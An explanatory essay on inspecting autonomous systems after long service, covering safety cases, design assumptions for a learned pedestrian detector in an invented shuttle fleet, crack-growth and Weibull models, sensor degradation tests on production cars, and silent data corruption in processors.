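# Inspecting autonomous systems after long operation, from worn sensors to learned components

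## What is inspected and why an inspection proves anything

In-service inspection is the planned examination of a machine, or of one of its parts, after a period of use and against a stated criterion. Airlines look for cracks in the skin panels of aircraft; garages measure brake pads. The practice matters most for safety-critical systems, which the committee behind the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. (The National Academies advise the United States government on science and engineering.)

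Whoever approves such a machine relies on design assumptions, which are conditions about a part, its use or its surroundings that must be true for the approved safety argument to hold. For example, the argument may assume that the brake pads are thick enough, or that the vehicle stays on the kind of road it was designed for. Years of operation can make an assumption false, and an inspection is one way to find out before somebody gets hurt.

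Engineers developed the practice of inspection on metal, rubber and wiring. Many newer machines also contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. A driverless vehicle, for instance, usually finds pedestrians with a neural network. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 workshop of researchers and industry practitioners, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue and observe that much current practice mirrors the methods for conventional computer-controlled machines.

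### Inspection, test, monitoring and maintenance

An inspection establishes the state of a part, such as its thickness, cracking or misalignment. A test makes the part do its job and compares the result with a requirement. The difference matters for equipment that mostly stands idle. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. While open, a valve that would need 20 seconds looks the same as a working one. The operator discovers the fault only in an emergency or when a technician closes the valve as a trial. Engineers call a periodic trial a proof test.

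In-service monitoring means continuously collecting data on how a system performs while it operates. It suits faults with symptoms a sensor can detect, because an alarm can then go off without anyone having to visit the system.

Maintenance is the broadest of the four terms. *Glossary*, from the French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, defines it as all technical, administrative and management actions that keep an asset able to perform its required function or restore that ability. Inspection often serves maintenance. In condition-based maintenance, for example, the mechanic assesses a part's physical condition before deciding what to do. The glossary describes degradation as an adverse change in physical condition. *Maintenance* (2017), CEN's European standard for this vocabulary, does not cover terms that apply only to software maintenance. Both vocabularies fit parts that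 wear, but a learned component is a file of numbers, so the terms need some care when applied to it.

### Random failures and systematic faults

Lundteigen and Rausand use "failure" to mean the event in which an item loses the ability to perform a required function, and "fault" to mean the state of being unable to do so. A fault can last for years. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides failures by cause.

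A random hardware failure, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-through bearing, results from degradation and occurs at a random time. Nobody can say when a particular joint will fail, but the failure rate may still be predictable. A note in *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, gives this predictability as the reason engineers can calculate with probabilities for such failures.

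A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake made at some stage, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or the like will remove it. The mistake often goes unnoticed until a particular condition triggers the failure, which then recurs every time that condition returns. As Lundteigen and Rausand point out, a system that has proved free of systematic faults under some conditions may still have them under others. If a fault lies in the design, code or training, every identical copy has it from the first day. Copies that meet the same trigger then fail together, which defeats the purpose of having spares.

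Chip makers must meet numerical targets for random hardware failures. They control systematic failures through a rigorous development process and, as Rajaram (2020) explains for the manufacturer Texas Instruments, leave them out of the random-failure figures. Users experience both kinds of failure, along with parts that have reached the end of their useful life. Lundteigen and Rausand report that failure rates in operation are often higher than manufacturers suggest, which is a reason to inspect machines in service as well as read their data sheets.

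Some failures do not fit this division neatly. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, found the definition of random hardware failure incomplete and raised the case of stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. The stored value is then wrong, even though the hardware may not have worn at all.

### How a learned component reaches a fleet

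To build a pedestrian detector, engineers collect a large number of images, and human workers mark every person in them. The network turns an image into a list of detected objects by doing arithmetic on the image and on its weights, the stored numbers that determine what the network computes, of which there may be millions or billions. Before training, neither the weights nor the outputs are useful. A training algorithm calculates the loss, a single score for how wrong the outputs are on the marked images, including missed people, misnamed objects and misjudged positions. It then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many times. The National Academies committee cautions that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about new images after deployment.

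After training the network, the engineers test it on images they kept out of the training, store the final weights as a file, and copy the file to every vehicle. The network is then frozen, so it gives the same output for the same input in its fifth year as in its first, unless somebody installs a new file or something corrupts the old one.

Any mistake left by training is a systematic fault in the sense above. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Every copy of that system has the same flaw, which can go unnoticed until one has to classify a bear on grass.

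In this invented example, an operator runs 1,000 driverless shuttles, each of which covers 40,000 miles a year. Over five years of service, the fleet has driven 200 million miles. All the shuttles carry the same pedestrian detector, unchanged since release. An encounter is one approach of a pedestrian or rider that the detector must report, and the miss rate is the share of encounters in which it fails to report the person in time. The miss rate was 1 in 10,000 at release, and the design limit is 2 in 10,000, which equal 100 and 200 misses per million encounters. A miss may not lead to a collision, because other sensors may detect the person or the person may step back. Real operators tend to update their software much more often, but keeping the detector unchanged separates the effects of time from the effects of new versions.

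### Four things to examine

After five years, an inspector can examine four things to check whether the shuttles still detect pedestrians as well as was assumed when they were approved.

The sensors come first, because everything else depends on their data. Cameras and other sensors are mounted on the outside of the vehicle, exposed to the weather, and an inspector can check whether a lens is clear and whether a camera still points where it should. The computing hardware comes second. Processors, memory and connectors are physical parts that can fail at random, like other hardware, and technicians can test them.

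An inspector can also check the stored weights by comparing the file in a shuttle with the file that the manufacturer released. This is usually done with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that will almost certainly differ if any part of the file does. The check would expose Morgan's upset bit if the error had reached the stored file. A match shows that the shuttle carries the approved detector, but not how good that detector is. Reading the weights will not help much with that either. The National Academies committee considers it impossible at present to inspect the internals of a large network for gaps in what it covers.

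The last object to inspect is the fit between the weights and the present world, which is not a part of any shuttle. Suppose a new kind of electric scooter, with a low seat and a canopy, becomes popular in year four. The detector's miss rate may rise even if the lenses, processors and weights are all in perfect order, because the new riders look unlike any in its training images. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change distribution shift. Inspecting the fit is practically the same as testing it, since somebody has to run the detector on present-day encounters, with a reliable record of who was there, and count the misses.

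### Two traditions of evidence

The scooter case falls between safety engineering and machine-learning research. The National Academies committee named the gap between the two fields as its most important finding. Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers have different methods, standards and cultures, and few occasions to meet.

Safety engineers work from a written specification for each component. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and set requirements. Then they show by test and analysis that the design meets those requirements, often in a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies committee lists maintenance and monitoring as a separate, later step. A learned component has no such written specification, only a set of training examples that cannot include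 every possible input, so an inspector cannot look up how the detector should handle a canopy scooter.

The two fields also differ in how much error they accept. The National Academies committee gives one error in a billion as a common baseline for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component. For ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph, it quotes 97.0% correct answers, a figure from a 2019 paper. These error rates differ by a factor of 30 million. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure counts photographs, while safety targets of this size usually count hours of operation. But a vehicle's camera takes thousands of images an hour, so counting errors per hour would not bring the learned component within the target. The committee does not expect existing learning methods to close the gap alone. It proposes designing the whole system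 to compensate, for example with radar and lidar (ranging by laser) that can work when camera recognition fails.

The two fields also measure different things, which matters at least as much for inspection. In a webinar reported in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the shuttles' encounters involves a wheelchair user at dusk, and that the detector misses 5% of those. In 10,000 encounters there are ten such people and, on average, 0.5 misses among them. The fleet can still have its overall rate of 1 miss in 10,000, well inside the limit, while wheelchair users at dusk face a risk 500 times the average.

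George Pappas, who chaired the committee, also said at the same event that safety engineers restrict the domain in which a machine works until they can vouch for it there, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. A driverless shuttle follows the first approach on paper, because its approval covers an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and places in which it may operate. But new scooters can still appear on an approved road in approved weather.

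Some assumptions behind a learned component also cannot be checked in advance. The National Academies committee singles out the assumption that the training data vary in all the important ways that future surprises will vary, and finds that nobody can verify it before deployment. Any check must therefore happen during service, but the committee found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components in operation. Hardware inspectors do have a worked-out form of argument for machines in service.

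### The inspection argument

An inspector's reading covers one item on one day, but the operator wants to conclude that the whole fleet is safe and will stay safe until the next inspection. The argument from the reading to that conclusion depends on six premises.

The shuttles' front brake pads are an example, again with invented figures. A new pad has 12 mm of friction material and loses 1 mm every 10,000 miles. The shuttle stops within the required distance as long as at least 3 mm remains. Mechanics check the pads every 20,000 miles, or twice a year for these shuttles.

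1. The design assumptions exist in writing and in measurable terms. The manual gives a minimum of 3 mm, and a mechanic can put a gauge on the pad. "Brakes in good order" would give the mechanic nothing to measure.
2. Deterioration follows a known course. A mechanic who finds 8 mm can work out that the pad will reach 3 mm after another 50,000 miles, or about 15 months.
3. The sample represents the population. If the workshop measures the pads of 50 shuttles and draws a conclusion about 1,000, the 50 must not all come from the flat side of town.
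4. The inspection detects the flaw. The gauge has to be accurate enough, here to half a millimetre, and the mechanic has to reach the inner pad as well as the outer one. A thickness gauge will also pass a thick pad with a crack in it.
5. The inspection comes before the flaw is dangerous. A pad loses 2 mm between visits, so one that measures 4.5 mm today is safe today and will be below the minimum before anybody looks again.
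6. The pass mark follows from what safety requires, and repair restores the item. The mark has to cover the minimum, the wear between visits and the error of the gauge: 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 mm. The minimum itself should come from braking trials and not from custom. A pad that fails goes in the bin, and its replacement puts the wheel back to 12 mm.

One false premise can make the conclusion wrong, however carefully the others were checked. Suppose pads on the hilly routes wear at twice the assumed rate. A pad that measures 5.5 mm, but may actually be 5.0 mm thick, passes. It loses 4 mm before the next visit and could arrive with 1 mm left, 2 mm below the minimum, even though the mechanic made no mistake.

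For the pedestrian detector, the conclusion would be that the miss rate will stay at or below 2 in 10,000 across the fleet until the next inspection. To reach that conclusion, the operator needs definitions of "encounter" and "miss" that two inspectors would apply the same way, and a rule for how the miss rate changes over the years. The sample must represent the fleet's encounters as well as its vehicles. The inspection must find misses, which by definition the detector does not report in time, and must find them before the rate has passed the limit. The operator also needs a reason for setting the limit at 2 rather than 1 or 5, and a repair that returns a failed detector to its approved state.

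## Design assumptions that can be checked in service

Inspection starts from assumptions written down in measurable terms. This was easy for the brake pads, since the manual gave a thickness and the mechanic had a gauge. The pedestrian detector depends on more conditions, some inside the shuttle and some on the street, and its engineers could train it without writing most of them down.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

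Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to show that a certain behaviour follows if certain conditions hold. Suppose a shuttle travels at up to 25 mph and, on a wet road, slows by 4 metres per second every second after a delay of half a second. At 25 mph, it covers 5.6 metres before the brakes act and another 15.6 metres while braking, about 21 metres in all. The engineers can then guarantee that it stops before reaching a person standing in the road, assuming the detector reports the person from at least 30 metres away and the brake pads are at least 3 mm thick.

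The detector can have a contract of the same kind. If the lens is clear, the camera is correctly aimed and the road users are of familiar kinds, the detector reports people by the time they are 30 metres away in all but 2 of 10,000 encounters. The braking contract assumes this guarantee. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest in a research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, that engineers who replace one component in such a chain may not need to verify the whole machine again, provided the new component meets the old contract.

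Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the logic as a formula. Let m be the engineers' model of the machine and x the data they used in design, such as training images. Let w be the real machine and e its real environment. Ĝ is a guarantee that the engineers established on the model, G is the matching guarantee about the real machine, and A is the assumption that links the two:

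(m and x satisfy Ĝ) and (A holds for w, e, m and x) ⇒ (w and e satisfy G)

The example given for A is that there is no distribution shift between the data in x and the situations in service. If A is false, G may still be true, but the engineers' proof that A implies G is no longer a reason to believe it.

### Safety cases and performance indicators

A safety case arranges this reasoning as a tree. The top claim is that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers split it into narrower claims until each one rests directly on evidence, such as a test report, and they note assumptions beside the claims that need them. For the shuttles, the claim that the detector misses at most 2 people in 10,000 rests on the release test and on the assumption that the people in that test resemble the people on the route.

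The operator needs a way to notice when an assumption like that stops being true. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold, based on measurement rather than theory and tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A camera that fails to detect 1% of objects may or may not be good enough, depending on the other sensors, so the 1% is not an indicator until somebody sets a limit for that vehicle. Smoothness in corners matters to passengers, but it is not an indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

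Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, traced the indicators through UL 4600. The standard requires developers to include them in the safety case, record which product version each measurement came from, and consider revising them with every software update. Developers must also supplement lagging indicators, such as collisions, with leading indicators that can give warning before anybody gets hurt, such as failed pedestrian detections by a single sensor.

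One bad event does not always violate an indicator. Koopman and Kane imagine an allowed rate of one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. The shuttle fleet drives about 64 million km a year, so even if incidents occurred at exactly that rate, it would have a 47% chance of at least one in any given year. The operator has to look at the whole fleet's record to tell bad luck from a trend.

A passing indicator is also weaker evidence than a failing one. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator passes, because the metric captures only some of the ways the claim can fail. And a large safety case has too many claims for each to have its own indicator.

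### Six assumptions for the shuttle

The table applies this to the pedestrian detector. The limits are invented.

| Assumption | Measurement and limit | Who measures | What a violation would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera is sharp | Contrast of fine lines on a test chart; at least 80% of the value at release | Depot technician | This shuttle's detector works from worse images than those in the release test, so the test result no longer covers it |
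| The camera points the right way | Angle between actual and recorded direction, from a target on the depot wall; at most 0.5° | Depot technician | The shuttle misplaces people, by 26 cm at a distance of 30 metres for each half degree |
| The processor calculates correctly | Outputs for 1,000 stored images, against the outputs at release; no difference | Test program at start-up | The shuttle has a hardware fault or the wrong supporting software |
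| The weights are unchanged | Checksum of the file, against the manufacturer's; exact match | Operator's software team | The shuttle carries a detector that nobody approved |
| The mix of road users is as expected | Share of encounters with a kind of person or vehicle absent from the release test; at most 1 in 1,000 | Reviewers who watch recordings | The release test is no evidence about these people |
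| The miss rate is within its limit | Misses among encounters that reviewers have confirmed; at most 2 in 10,000 | Independent assessor | The claim about the detector is false for the whole fleet |

Because all 1,000 shuttles carry the same weights, an excessive miss rate affects every one of them and no depot can repair it, whereas a blurred lens affects one shuttle and a technician can clean it. A technician or a computer can check the cameras, the processor and the weights in minutes. Measuring the mix of road users and the miss rate is harder, because people have to look at the street and decide who was there.

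The reviewers need a list of categories, and "other" may be the most informative. A steady rise in "other" would show the operator that something new was on the road before anyone had named it. Onboard monitors could track some of these quantities between inspections.

### What researchers state and what AMLAS records

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on machines in which software controls physical equipment. They extracted 423 assumptions, leaving out any that no observation could contradict, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags in four groups.

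Modelling assumptions, which concern how well a mathematical model represents the machine, accounted for 53.8% of the tags. External constraints, such as other people's behaviour or possible faults, made up 19.0%, and physical assumptions, such as timing and actuator limits, made up 18.7%. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Camera sharpness, camera alignment and the miss rate, which make up half of the shuttle's table, would all be in this smallest group. Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare, because most papers that included a network treated it as a generic mathematical function.

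One proof in the survey assumes that no more than k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. A technician could check this assumption by counting the missing measurements in a log.

The survey covers only published papers that offer explicit guarantees, and Li and colleagues caution that companies may record assumptions that researchers leave out of papers to save space. The survey's broad modelling tags may also include some assumptions about sensors. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the literature than of any gap in practice.

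AMLAS, a method from the University of York, includes recording assumptions as a formal step. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, engineers add to a safety case for the learned component.

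The worked example is a stop sign detector. The engineers start with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, estimate how many signs the vehicle will pass in that distance, and allow for its top speed, its worst-case braking and the number of camera frames in which each sign appears. From this they conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames.

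Each of these numbers depends on further assumptions. If the operator later raised the top speed, 80 metres might be too short. A detector could also reach 95% either by missing one in twenty frames of every sign, which is probably harmless, or by missing every frame of one sign in twenty. The shuttle's miss rate therefore counts encounters instead of frames.

For deployment, AMLAS requires a log of assumptions about the computing hardware, the types of sensor, the supporting software and the distribution of inputs that the component will meet. The log also covers the strategy for detecting when somebody uses the component outside its safe scope. The engineers check the real vehicle against this log. In the stop-sign illustration, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights at lower precision, so the engineers repeat the tests on that computer. A shuttle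 inspector would need the checksum of the converted file, since the checksum of the original training file would never match.

Such a log gives an inspector most of the shuttle's table. Paterson and colleagues list as an open question how to keep checking its entries through years of service.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

A safety case that was correct at release can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error, according to work by Cârlan and Gallina cited in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper proposes linking each claim to its evidence in a form that software can read. A monitor would reopen a claim when an assumption failed in service or a confidence score fell below a set level. After a software update, engineers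 would renew only the evidence that the update affected.

The team's demonstration was narrower. They modelled a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down above one radiation level and stops above a higher one. A program called PRISM calculated probabilities from the model, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties to check, the team's software runs PRISM again and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case. The team added the links for monitors by hand but left the monitors themselves, the handling of updates and all learned components to future work, so no measurement from a working robot has yet reopened a claim.

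Paterson and colleagues describe an example closer to the shuttles. Denney and Pai built a framework of this type, with indicators and recovery mechanisms, for uncrewed aircraft that use neural networks to help them taxi. Zheng and colleagues also call for continuous assurance cases, in which evidence from the field can strengthen or invalidate a claim, but they do not demonstrate one. A shuttle operator could do the same job on paper for six assumptions by naming the claim each one supports and a person who must reopen that claim.

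### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

An operator can only check an assumption that somebody has noticed. A learned component has training data instead of a written specification, so any regularity in the data can become an assumption without anyone deciding that it should.

In the stop-sign illustration, the vehicle will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany. The engineers remove some signs that do not exist on British roads, but the remaining images would still show traffic keeping to the right. A detector trained on them might use a position at the right-hand edge of the road as a clue to a sign, much as the bear detector used snow. The engineers also list the conditions under which the detector must work: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The levels they give for these conditions allow 1,728 combinations, but none specifies which side of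 the road traffic uses.

Scooters with canopies pose the same problem. The manufacturer never wrote down that scooter riders sit upright with nothing over their heads, but every rider in the training images did. The assumption is obvious once the new scooters are on the street, but until then it is one of countless regularities in the images, most of which will never matter.

If a hidden assumption matters, its failure should eventually show in the miss rate. It may show late, though, because misses in a small group may barely change the average, as happened with the wheelchair users at dusk. If 1 encounter in 10,000 involves a canopy scooter and the detector misses half of these scooters, the overall miss rate rises only from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000, which is still within the limit.

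Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of indicators, one of which flags any loss that occurs while all the lower-level indicators pass. Such a loss is a sign that the safety case lacked a relevant assumption or the means to check it. An operator could apply the same test to near misses and so learn of the gap before anyone is injured. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tried the idea on a fleet.

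Paterson and colleagues report that a system to help diagnose prostate cancer, developed with AMLAS, showed a hazard in hospital use that its designers had not listed. The software could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis.

### Violations that do no harm

An assumption can also fail while the shuttle remains safe. Suppose a technician finds a camera misaligned by 0.7°, when the limit is 0.5°. The shuttle has been misjudging the positions of people 30 metres away by 37 cm. But it leaves a gap of at least a metre around everyone, and its lidar also measures positions, so nobody was in danger. Ratiu and colleagues expect low-level violations to be fairly common, because safety margins and backup mechanisms keep them from spreading to the whole vehicle.

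The violation falsifies the claim about the camera but not the top-level claim of the safety case. Grounding the fleet over one crooked bracket would be an overreaction, but if the operator ignores the violation because nothing happened, safety will depend on the lidar that was meant to be the camera's backup. The engineers should find out which margin absorbed the error and whether another assumption already relies on it. If they conclude that the 0.5° limit was stricter than necessary, they should record the new limit and the reason for it in the safety case.

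A change on the street can also be harmless. Zheng and colleagues note that a distribution shift may leave operation safe but invalidate the measurements used to set a threshold. If a new test shows that the detector finds canopy riders as reliably as anyone else, the old assumption about road users was false, but no rider faced extra danger. The engineers can widen the assumption and add the new test as evidence.

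### Inspecting without a complete specification

An inspector compares an item with its specification, but a learned component does not have a complete one. Zheng and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety requirements concern objects, distances and times instead of pixels. An inspector can test a requirement such as "Report a person by 30 metres in all but 2 of 10,000 encounters" without knowing how the network turns an image into a report. Similarly, a mechanic can inspect brakes without knowing the chemistry of the pad.

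The reply is correct but limited, and it justifies inspecting the miss rate. But a specification of behaviour can be incomplete too. Somebody has to decide whether a child in a cargo bicycle counts as a separate person, and a miss rate means little without a description of the streets, weather and traffic it covers. Paterson and colleagues consider the completeness of such descriptions a subject of ongoing research.

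The inspector also needs to know what was on the street. Zheng and colleagues warn that if perception misses a pedestrian, the rest of the software can reason correctly about a scene without that pedestrian. The shuttle's log would then show an empty crossing and no driving errors, so the operator has to compare the log with a record that does not depend on the detector.

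## How sensors and computers wear

Premise 2 of the inspection argument is that deterioration follows a known course, as it does for the shuttle's brake pads. Engineers call the rule it follows a degradation model. To plan inspections, they need to know how fast damage grows with time or use, and how much damage the part can take before it fails. The operator knows both for the pads, but deterioration in the shuttle's cameras, radars and processors is harder to describe.

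### Cracks that grow by a known law

Metal fatigue is the classic case. Each flight inflates an airliner's cabin and lets it down again, so the skin stretches and relaxes once per flight, and a small crack in it gets slightly longer every time. Paris's law, which the engineer Paul Paris proposed in the early 1960s, gives the growth per cycle:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, with ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Here a is the crack size (half its length, for a crack through a wide plate), N is the number of cycles, and Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. ΔK measures how strongly that stress concentrates at the tip. Engineers find C and m by growing cracks in samples of the alloy.

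Take the illustrative values m = 4, C = 4 × 10⁻¹¹ (for growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m) and Δσ = 100 MPa. The law then simplifies to

da/dN = CΔσ⁴π²a² ≈ 0.0395a²

Suppose an inspector finds a 2 mm crack and the panel becomes unsafe at 40 mm. Integrating between those sizes gives

N ≈ (1/0.0395) × (1/0.002 − 1/0.040) ≈ 12,000 flights

The crack takes about 6,300 of those flights to grow from 2 to 4 mm, but only about 630 to grow from 20 to 40 mm. A straight-line extrapolation from the growth rate at 2 mm would give the panel a life of 240,000 flights, 20 times too long.

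The calculated life is sensitive to its inputs. If the stress is 10% higher than assumed, the life falls to about 8,200 flights. If the inspector recorded a 3 mm crack as 2 mm, it falls to about 7,800. Engineers therefore schedule several inspections within the calculated life. The law also describes only the middle stage of crack growth, since very short cracks and those close to final fracture grow differently.

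### Failure times without a visible flaw

Many parts give an inspector nothing to measure. For these, engineers often fit a Weibull model to the ages at which earlier parts failed:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/η)^β)

F(t) is the share of parts that have failed by age t, and η is the age by which 63% have failed. The shape parameter β describes how the risk of failure changes with age. If β is below 1, the risk falls, because weak parts fail early and leave the population. If β is 1, the risk is constant. If β is above 1, the risk rises, as it does when parts wear out.

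Suppose each shuttle's computer has a cooling fan with η = 10 years and β = 3. About 0.1% of the fans fail in their first year and about 12% within five years, so the operator of 1,000 shuttles should expect to replace nearly 120 in that time. Of the fans that reach five years, another 9% fail in the sixth. The model helps the operator order spares, but it gives all surviving fans of the same age the same risk, so it cannot identify which fan will fail next. It also depends on records from similar fans in similar conditions, and a new type of part has no such records.

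### Simulated wear on cameras and radars

Cars with cameras and radars now have to work for a long time. By 2021, the average vehicle on the road was 12.1 years old. This was one reason why Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) studied lasting sensor damage in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*. The study, done at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out temporary dirt and faults that a car can easily diagnose, such as a dead sensor.

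The researchers imitated the damage with surrogate materials. For cameras and lidars, they sandblasted clear acrylic sheets to resemble heavy pitting and coated others with shellac, a tint, an off-gassing film, or silicone sealant to imitate tree sap. For radars, they covered plastic panels with blacktop, epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy, spruce needles, or a combination of body filler and mesh. The filler represented grime behind a bumper or a poor bumper repair. They made each material at low, medium and high severity.

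In the component tests, a car carrying the sensors drove towards, away from and in a slalom behind a second car, at lower and higher speeds. Satellite positioning gave the true distance between them. Most of the sheets did not change the maximum range at which the camera detected the second car, but with shellac, the camera never detected it in three of the four manoeuvres, at any severity. With the radars, the materials affected the strength of the returning signal more than the measured position, and the change in strength could delay detection.

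These tests may overstate how well some of the sensors perform. For the lidars and some radars, the researchers used the known position of the second car to pick out the data points that belonged to it. A vehicle on the road has to find those points without that information.

### Three production cars

Stowe and colleagues then attached the radar panels to three production cars and drove each one at 25 mph towards a stationary soft dummy car. They left the cameras clear. The table gives the results for Vehicle 1. "Lost" means that both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking failed.

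| Material over the radar | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Blacktop | Worked | Lost | Lost |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Lost | Lost | Not run |
| Body filler and mesh | Worked | Worked | Lost |
| Spruce needles | Worked | Worked | Lost |

Vehicle 1 either gave the warning and braked or did neither. Vehicles 2 and 3 kept both functions with all 15 panels. All three cars combined radar with camera data, so the difference may come from how each manufacturer's software uses them. Stowe and colleagues suggest that Vehicle 1 may have relied more on the strength of the radar echo. Adaptive cruise control still engaged on every car in every trial, perhaps because it has more time to find and follow the car ahead.

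The dashboard warnings did not reliably indicate these losses. To find out whether Vehicle 1 monitored its own radar, the researchers fitted the panel with the most steel-reinforced epoxy and repeated the test. A fault message appeared only after about three more runs, or about 15 minutes. The car then switched off cruise control, collision warning and emergency braking, and all three came back after the researchers removed the panel and restarted the car. Vehicle 3 displayed warnings during its tests even though both functions still worked, while Vehicle 2 never displayed any.

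Manufacturers told the team that they disable an assistance function when a health check finds degraded performance, because the driver remains responsible. The shuttles have no driver, so the equivalent would be to stop. At 20 mph, a shuttle would cover five miles in the 15 minutes that Vehicle 1 took to display its message.

The researchers tested lane detection on Vehicles 1 and 3 with the optical sheets in front of the windscreen camera. Each car drove at 35 mph along a straight track with a dashed yellow line on its left and a solid white line on its right. Even with a clear camera, Vehicle 1 missed the left line about 60% of the time. Tint, sealant and shellac greatly worsened its detection of both lines, while the off-gassing film mainly affected the left one. On Vehicle 3, detection was worst with the heaviest sandblasting and with low and medium shellac.

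### When more damage did less harm

High-severity shellac caused fewer errors on Vehicle 3 than either of the lighter grades. The researchers had graded the shellac by the number of coats, but the thickest sample had fewer air bubbles, so it may have distorted the light less. Medium sealant also caused very few errors on that car, fewer than low or high sealant. In the component tests, one short-range radar located the other car more accurately as the body filler got thicker. Some other degraded sensors gave more consistent readings, probably because the material filtered out weak stray signals.

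Chance may explain part of this, since the team tested each condition only once on the production cars. But an inspector who ranked the shellac samples by thickness would still have got the order wrong for Vehicle 3.

The surrogates also limit what an operator can conclude. Stowe and colleagues did not test sensors that had aged in service. They degraded the radar or the camera of a production car but never both, although a muddy road can dirty the two together. They measured how a layer affects a sensor but not how many years the layer takes to form, and an operator would need both for a degradation model.

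### Cameras that point the wrong way

A clean sensor can still be misaligned. Autobody News, a trade publication for collision repairers, reported on a test of a 2024 Nissan Altima that had covered 13,000 miles without a collision or repair. Before the testers calibrated it, the car hit the target in four of seven tests. It did better after a careful calibration and, to the testers' surprise, after a poor one. Brunno Moretti of Ascential Technologies, the equipment company behind the test, took this as a sign that ordinary wear had shifted the sensor brackets.

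The test cannot establish that, because nobody had tested the same car when it was new. Its sensors may have left the factory misaligned, or it may never have been able to pass. Moretti also described runs after poor calibration in which the car gave no alerts and did not brake, which makes it hard to tell how the calibrations compared overall. He acknowledged that this was one study of one vehicle. He also raised the idea of treating calibration as routine maintenance, in which his company has a commercial interest.

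Insurance data, however, are evidence against rapid, widespread drift. According to Autobody News, the company's own white paper cites a Highway Loss Data Institute finding that Subarus and Hondas with driver assistance still had lower crash claim rates when more than five years old. But claim rates do not measure the angle of any single camera, and because they average over many cars, a badly aligned minority could go unnoticed.

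Repairs are a more obvious cause of misalignment. Moretti listed shortcuts his company knew of, such as calibrating outdoors on uneven ground or using a garage door as the flat plate for a radar. On the Altima, a technician can also clamp the camera into its bracket wrongly and leave it a few degrees off. An error of 3° would make a shuttle misplace a person 30 metres away by 1.6 metres, more than the one-metre gap it leaves around people.

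Such an error appears on the day of the repair, so a wear rate can't predict it. The operator has to check the angle after every repair as well as on schedule. The *ADAS Functionality and Integrity Act* (2025), a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would have NHTSA study tests that owners and independent garages could use to verify driver assistance after calibration.

### Processors that calculate wrongly

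Transistors also wear, switching more slowly as voltage and heat gradually alter the insulating layer inside each one. Current also displaces metal in the fine wiring, which raises its resistance. Chip designers allow for this by making calculations finish some margin of time before the clock tick that is their deadline. While the margin lasts, an old chip gives the same outputs as a new one. Once it is gone, the slowest calculations can miss the tick, and the chip may give wrong results for some inputs but not others.

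A processor can return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google and Meta brought the problem to wide attention in 2021 with reports from their data centres. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips like those cosmic rays cause. It attributes the higher rate to denser circuits in the processors that run neural networks, many of them graphics processors (GPUs). Some devices began to fail computational checks only after months of use.

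Operators of large clusters see the effects regularly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) quotes reports from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, which works out to about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated one corruption event every week or two while training Gemini.

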